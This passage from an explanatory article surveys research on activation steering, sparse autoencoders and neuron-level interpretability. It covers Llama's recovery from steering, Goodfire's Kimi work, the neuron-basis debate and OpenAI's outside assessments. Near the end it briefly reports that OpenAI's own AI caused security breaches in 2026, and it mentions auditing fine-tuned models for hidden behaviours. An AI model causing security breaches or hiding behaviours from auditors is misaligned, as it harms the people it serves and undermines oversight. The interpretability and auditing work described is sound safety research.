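Here $\hat{x}$ is $x$ scaled to length 1. The researchers passed the rotated activations through several layers and measured how quickly the output changed with $\theta$. Where it changes slowly, the layers bring different inputs closer together, and the researchers call such a region a basin. Activations from ordinary text lay in separate basins, with regions of rapid change between them. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving only the activation of a response's first token into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

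On this account, steering moves an activation from one basin to another, and it fails if the push falls short of the target basin or overshoots it. The team tested this by steering Llama 3.1 from English into Chinese, choosing a strength for each token that would move the activation into the target basin. On web text not used for tuning, 6.6% of output tokens were not Chinese, compared with 8.2% using the best fixed strength. The gain is small, but it is what the theory predicts.

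Overshooting would explain why R1 stops dividing at a strength of 8, but it would explain the return to multiplying only if the layers pull an overshot activation back into its original basin. Finlayson and colleagues did not show that layers do this, and their experiments used Llama, OLMo and Qwen models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Recovery from steering in Llama 3.3 70B

The most careful study of resistance to steering is *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Murat Cubuktepe, with the R1 post. The researchers asked five non-reasoning models 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet. While a model answered, they added an unrelated feature, such as one for cooking terms, at every token it wrote. For the two Llama models, they used Goodfire's SAEs.

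Claude 4.5 Haiku split each response into attempts wherever the model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. McKenzie and colleagues set each feature's strength so that first attempts averaged about 30. In one case, a feature for body positions led Llama 3.3 70B to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation, which scored 75 despite a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

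Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials. It recovered, meaning that its last attempt was better than its first, in 3.8% of all steered trials. The four smaller models recovered in under 1%. No model restarted its answer in 7,892 trials without steering. The effect does not depend on SAE features, since steering with directions computed from Wikipedia articles gave a recovery rate of 3.6%.

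In a separate test of Llama 3.3 70B at ten steering strengths, restarts and successful recoveries were both most common slightly below the usual setting, at 2.7% and 1.0% of responses respectively. At higher strengths, the text broke down into repetition. There were about 226 responses at each strength, so these peaks amount to roughly six restarts and two recoveries, and their exact position is uncertain.

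McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features that contribute to the recovery. They picked out 26 by comparing the model's activity on its own answers with its activity on the same answers shuffled among the wrong questions. Setting these features to zero during steering cut the rate of multiple attempts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, so most restarts still happened without them. Setting 26 random features of similar activity to zero did not reduce recovery. But about half of the chosen features were no more active when the text was off-topic than when it was on-topic, so they are not a simple detector of mistakes.

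A model might start again because something in its activations is wrong or because it reads its own off-topic text. To test this, the researchers gave an unsteered Llama 3.3 70B the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered responses as the start of its own answer. The unsteered model started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of its corrections improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the steering itself seems to interfere with correction.

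Reading its own text may not fully explain how the model stays on topic afterwards, while the steering continues. For 447 recoveries, the team compared the text after the correction with two other steered continuations:

| Steered text | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| No text supplied beforehand | 8.7 |
| After an on-topic passage of matching length | 30.4 |
| After the model's own correction | 54.5 |

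The on-topic passage raised the score by 21.8 points and the model's own correction raised it by 45.8, so ordinary on-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement. The other half could come from an internal mechanism or from the wording of the correction, which may keep the model on topic better than a general passage does. Case selection may also widen the gap, because the researchers started from responses in which the model had already recovered.

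### What this means for R1

The Llama results support Goodfire's hypothesis that a model can recover while steering continues, but weaken the rest of it. Llama 3.3 70B is not a reasoning model, so recovery does not require reasoning training, and the restart does not require any monitoring of internal state. Training a model to correct itself may not make its corrections better. When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction, it started again more often, but the share of corrections that helped stayed the same. They tried only one training recipe, which was much simpler than DeepSeek's.

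The study does not replicate the R1 finding, because the two effects respond differently to steering strength. Llama's recoveries were most common at moderate strength and became rarer as steering increased, while R1's normal behaviour came back above the strengths at which steering worked. McKenzie and colleagues also counted only explicit restarts, and Goodfire did not report whether R1 wrote anything like "wait" before it returned to normal. R1's traces could partly show how that return happens. If R1 at a strength of 8 begins to divide, refers back to the word "times" in the question and starts again, its own text may be enough to explain the return. If it multiplies from the start, the correction must happen inside the model before any wrong text appears.

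There is also little sign so far that other reasoning models resist strong steering. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B towards calling a tool, they changed 16% of its decisions at a strength of 4, 38% at 8 and 62% at 12. GLM-Z1-9B mostly followed the same pattern, although on one benchmark steering it away from tool calls had little effect at any strength. The thinking traces often justified the new decision instead of resisting it. Asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, the steered Qwen3-4B reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. But the strengths in this study may have been too low to show a return to normal behaviour like R1's, which appeared only above the range where steering worked.

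## Goodfire's research after the release, from April 2025 to November 2026

On 17 April 2025, about a day after it published the R1 autoencoders, Goodfire announced a $50 million funding round led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic among the investors. Goodfire said the money would pay for more interpretability research and further work on Ember, its interface for steering Llama models with SAE features. At that point SAEs were both its main research tool and the basis of its product.

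Eric Ho founded Goodfire in June 2024 with Daniel Balsam and Thomas McGrath, according to Contrary Research. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an undated Sequoia Capital interview, Ho says the longer-term aim is to design neural networks intentionally instead of just growing them from data. The host, Sonya Huang, credits his team with disentangling superposition, the packing of several concepts into single neurons. Superposition is the main reason for training SAEs. By late 2026, a Goodfire researcher was arguing that the best-known evidence for it had been misread.

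### An autoencoder for Kimi K2 Thinking

The direct successor to the R1 autoencoders is an SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Goodfire's post *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how the company collected the SAE's training data. The post is undated, but it must be from November 2025 or later, since Moonshot released the model that month.

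Goodfire estimates that tens of millions of tokens can be enough to train a useful SAE for a smaller model, but that a model the size of Kimi needs billions. It collected activations from one layer of Kimi for 3 billion tokens. Even compressed, the activations took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. At 100 tokens per second, collecting them would have taken nearly a year.

To collect Kimi's activations faster, Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for running large models efficiently. It had Kimi read prepared texts rather than write new ones, because a model can process many tokens of an existing text in parallel but must generate new tokens one after another. The model was split across eight graphics processors, so Goodfire copied the activations at a point in the layer where the processors had just combined their partial results.

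Each copy first went to a reserved part of the GPU's memory, so that the model could keep running. One background process moved it to the computer's main memory, and another wrote it to disk. SGLang splits long texts and mixes pieces of unrelated ones to run faster, so the second process also had to regroup the activations by text and record each token's position, which is needed to look up the passages that activate a feature.

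The system processed 14,000 tokens per second on each group of eight GPUs. At that rate, ten groups can process 3 billion tokens in about six hours, compared with close to a week for a simpler method on the same hardware.

Goodfire then trained the SAE and turned its features up or down to steer Kimi while the model was writing its thinking trace. Steering in this way can change the course of a trace that has already begun. The company stressed this because, in its view, a prompt generally changes a model's output but not its reasoning. That overstates the contrast, since a model also writes its thinking trace in response to the prompt.

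Goodfire does not report whether R1's two oddities recurred in Kimi. Kimi would have been a good test, because it is also a very large mixture-of-experts model that reasons at length. Steering in the middle of a trace cannot show whether Kimi has the delayed start, since by then the model has already written any stock opening it uses. To test for the return to normal behaviour, Goodfire would have had to raise the steering strength step by step and describe the outputs.

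### From steering to training

In a notice dated February 2026 on its first write-up about Llama, Goodfire announced without giving a reason that it had deprecated its SAE demo and API. The company no longer offered steering with SAE features as a public service.

On 5 February McGrath published *Intentionally Designing the Future of AI*, and on the same day Goodfire announced its next funding round in a post titled *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The company had already used the phrase "intentional design of AI systems" in an early mission statement, but more of its work now went into training.

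For example, Ai2, a non-profit research institute, describes a September 2026 project in which Goodfire used the institute's openly published materials for the later stages of training language models. These stages include preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how the training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples, and tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains in ability.

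Fixing the training data avoids some of the problems with steering, which has to be applied every time the model runs and may work only within a narrow range of strengths, as it did in R1. The data needs to be fixed only once, but this requires access to it. DeepSeek released R1's weights without its training data, so outsiders cannot trace R1's habits to their source in this way.

### Curved representations

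In May 2026 Goodfire published three pieces of research on neural geometry, the shapes that a model's activations form: *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* (7 May), *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (14 May) and *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (21 May). A manifold is a smooth curve or surface. Each SAE feature is a single straight direction, so if a model stores a concept along a curve, an SAE may need several features to cover it, none of which represents the whole concept.

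Curvature also matters for steering. Suppose a model stored the months as twelve points on a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0) and April at (0, 1). The straight direction from January to April is (−1, 1), so steering at strength $\alpha$ gives

$$x' = (1,0) + \alpha(-1,1) = (1-\alpha,\ \alpha)$$

At a strength of 1, the activation lands on April. At 0.5 it is inside the circle, where there is no month, and at 3 it is at (−2, 3), far outside. Steering along the circle would pass through February and March on the way to April and stay within the region the model normally uses.

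If many concepts are curved in this way, straight-line steering should work only within a limited range of strengths, as Goodfire saw with R1's "Division" feature. Beyond that range, later layers would receive activations unlike any the model normally produces, which could explain why strong steering leads to incoherent text. But the example doesn't explain why R1 would return to its normal behaviour, because as $\alpha$ grows past 1, the activation moves further from both January and April.

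### The case for neurons

By the autumn, some of Goodfire's researchers had gone further and were questioning whether SAEs were needed at all. They proposed studying the model's own neurons. These are the hidden units of its multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. In Qwen and many other current models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input $x$ to get its activation $a$, and then adds a fixed vector $v$, scaled by $a$, to the residual stream $r$:

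$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad r' = r + a\,v$$

The vectors $g$, $u$ and $v$ are part of the model's weights. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. The second equation has the same form as steering, with $a$ as the strength and $v$ as the direction. Since $a$ can be positive or negative, a neuron has two "poles", which may have different roles.

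Early attempts to interpret neurons in language models went badly. In 2023 Anthropic rated the interpretability of a small model's neurons on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. Researchers on an OpenAI project that year could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by their most generous measure. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata blames poor tools and a misreading of the early evidence. Cammarata had helped produce some of that evidence by starting the OpenAI project before moving to Goodfire.

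The essay begins with InceptionV1, an older image-recognition model. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none in its last layer were easy to interpret. Researchers took this as a sign of superposition, in which a network without enough neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated things. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly interpretable. Smaller versions had more general neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had a separate neuron for each kind.

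For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The exact figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron is most active on text about the Titanic and weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. It also responds when the next word is likely to be "boat". Cammarata's tool at first listed this as an unrelated job because the tool looked only at the preceding text.

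Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures arise because a neuron starts with one meaning and extends to others during training. A neuron that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". People can invent a link between almost any two inputs, so examining a neuron only after training gives weak evidence for this idea. Cammarata's observations of neurons during training are stronger evidence, because they show the order in which the meanings appeared.

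The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. Its authors include McGrath, who led Goodfire's first Llama SAE project, and Owen Lewis, who co-wrote the R1 post. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, the router chooses experts with a total of 4,096 neurons for each token. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations, or 7.8%, and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

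They then traced what drives each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped the results into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for "tornado".

AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, a model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Token-by-token predictions of a neuron's strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing it. The descriptions could also be used to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

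The 95% figure comes from an easy comparison, because little random text has anything to do with Colorado. Telling Colorado from a neighbouring state would be harder, and Ma and colleagues showed with SAE features that plausible labels often fail once someone looks for exceptions. The 73% figure is more informative because the description must predict the strength of each activation, and the test connects that prediction to the neuron's effect on the model.

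testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a related concern. One of the original purposes of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour that appears only in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on ordinary text may miss a rare mode that matters in such a situation.

### What the neuron work says about SAEs and reasoning

Tigges and colleagues object to SAEs because researchers who use them study "a learned proxy" instead of the model itself. Cammarata similarly describes an SAE as a second model that people examine in place of the first. The objection applies to the R1 autoencoders, since Goodfire never reported how accurately they reconstruct R1's activations. A neuron's activation needs no reconstruction because the model computes it directly.

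Working with neurons has its own drawbacks. R1 has about 30 million of them, roughly a thousand times the number of features in Goodfire's math SAE. People could not examine them all by hand, so Goodfire has AI agents examine most of them. Neurons are also found only in the MLP part of a model, while the residual stream that an SAE reads includes the output of the attention layers too.

Reasoning appears to depend on more than the strongest activations. Tigges and colleagues devote part of their paper to "restoring reasoning with double-negative activations", which suggests that their pruning had damaged it. If the term refers to cases where $g \cdot x$ and $u \cdot x$ are both negative, SiLU would keep most of these activations small, and a cut based on size would tend to remove them. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the 2.9% figure to a model like R1, because loss is an average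 over many tokens, and a reasoning model can fail because of a few wrong steps in a trace of thousands.

### Responses to the neuron work

Cammarata's essay spread widely, but several researchers were sceptical. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three of their objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture.

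The charge that it was a hunch became somewhat weaker three weeks later, when Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. Hilton's objection still stands. Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron poles with one main function, and a complete list of those functions would not explain how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata accepted that some people had taken the claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Nanda's response is consistent with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), in which the DeepMind team had announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to methods that directly solve practical safety problems.

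A study of 23 open models tested how far the sparsity result generalises. In a post of 28 November, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. Within each of four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose in every family:

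| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The number of neurons matters more than the share when following a computation from start to finish. Even if every neuron had a clear description, an explanation involving 286,000 of them for one token would be far too long to read. They may not all be relevant to a particular question, though, and inneratom-ai credits the research organisation Transluce with showing in November 2025 that neuron circuits can be both sparse and faithful to the model.

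The study also found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is still sparse by its measure, but less so than Goodfire's original figure suggests. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons, the share of neurons that Goodfire had kept rose from about 8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

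Some of the apparent selectivity of neurons in mixture-of-experts models may come from the router. Each expert receives only the tokens the router sends it, so its neurons have fewer kinds of text to respond to. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It had not yet run this check on the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

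Goodfire got partial support from the Anthropic Fellows Program. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

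One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" to the output both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases. An automated description based on the passages that activate the neuron did not mention "John". Labels for SAE features can miss a feature's effect on the output in the same way.

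In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers tested practical uses of neurons. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. For detecting harmful text, neurons were better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features had the same weakness in DeepMind's tests of March 2025. Using neurons instead has not fixed it, but does remove the need to train an SAE.

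### Access to OpenAI's models

While OpenAI was trying to understand how its own AI had caused security breaches in the summer of 2026, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that the talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Cammarata's research particularly interested Altman.

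On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, that will assess the company's models. They will independently evaluate the models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. Goodfire's work on Llama, R1 and Kimi depended on weights that anyone can download, but OpenAI does not publish the weights of its leading models. The arrangement has rules on publication and conflicts of interest. The conflict-of-interest rules matter in Goodfire's case because it has discussed a sale to OpenAI and has Anthropic as an investor.
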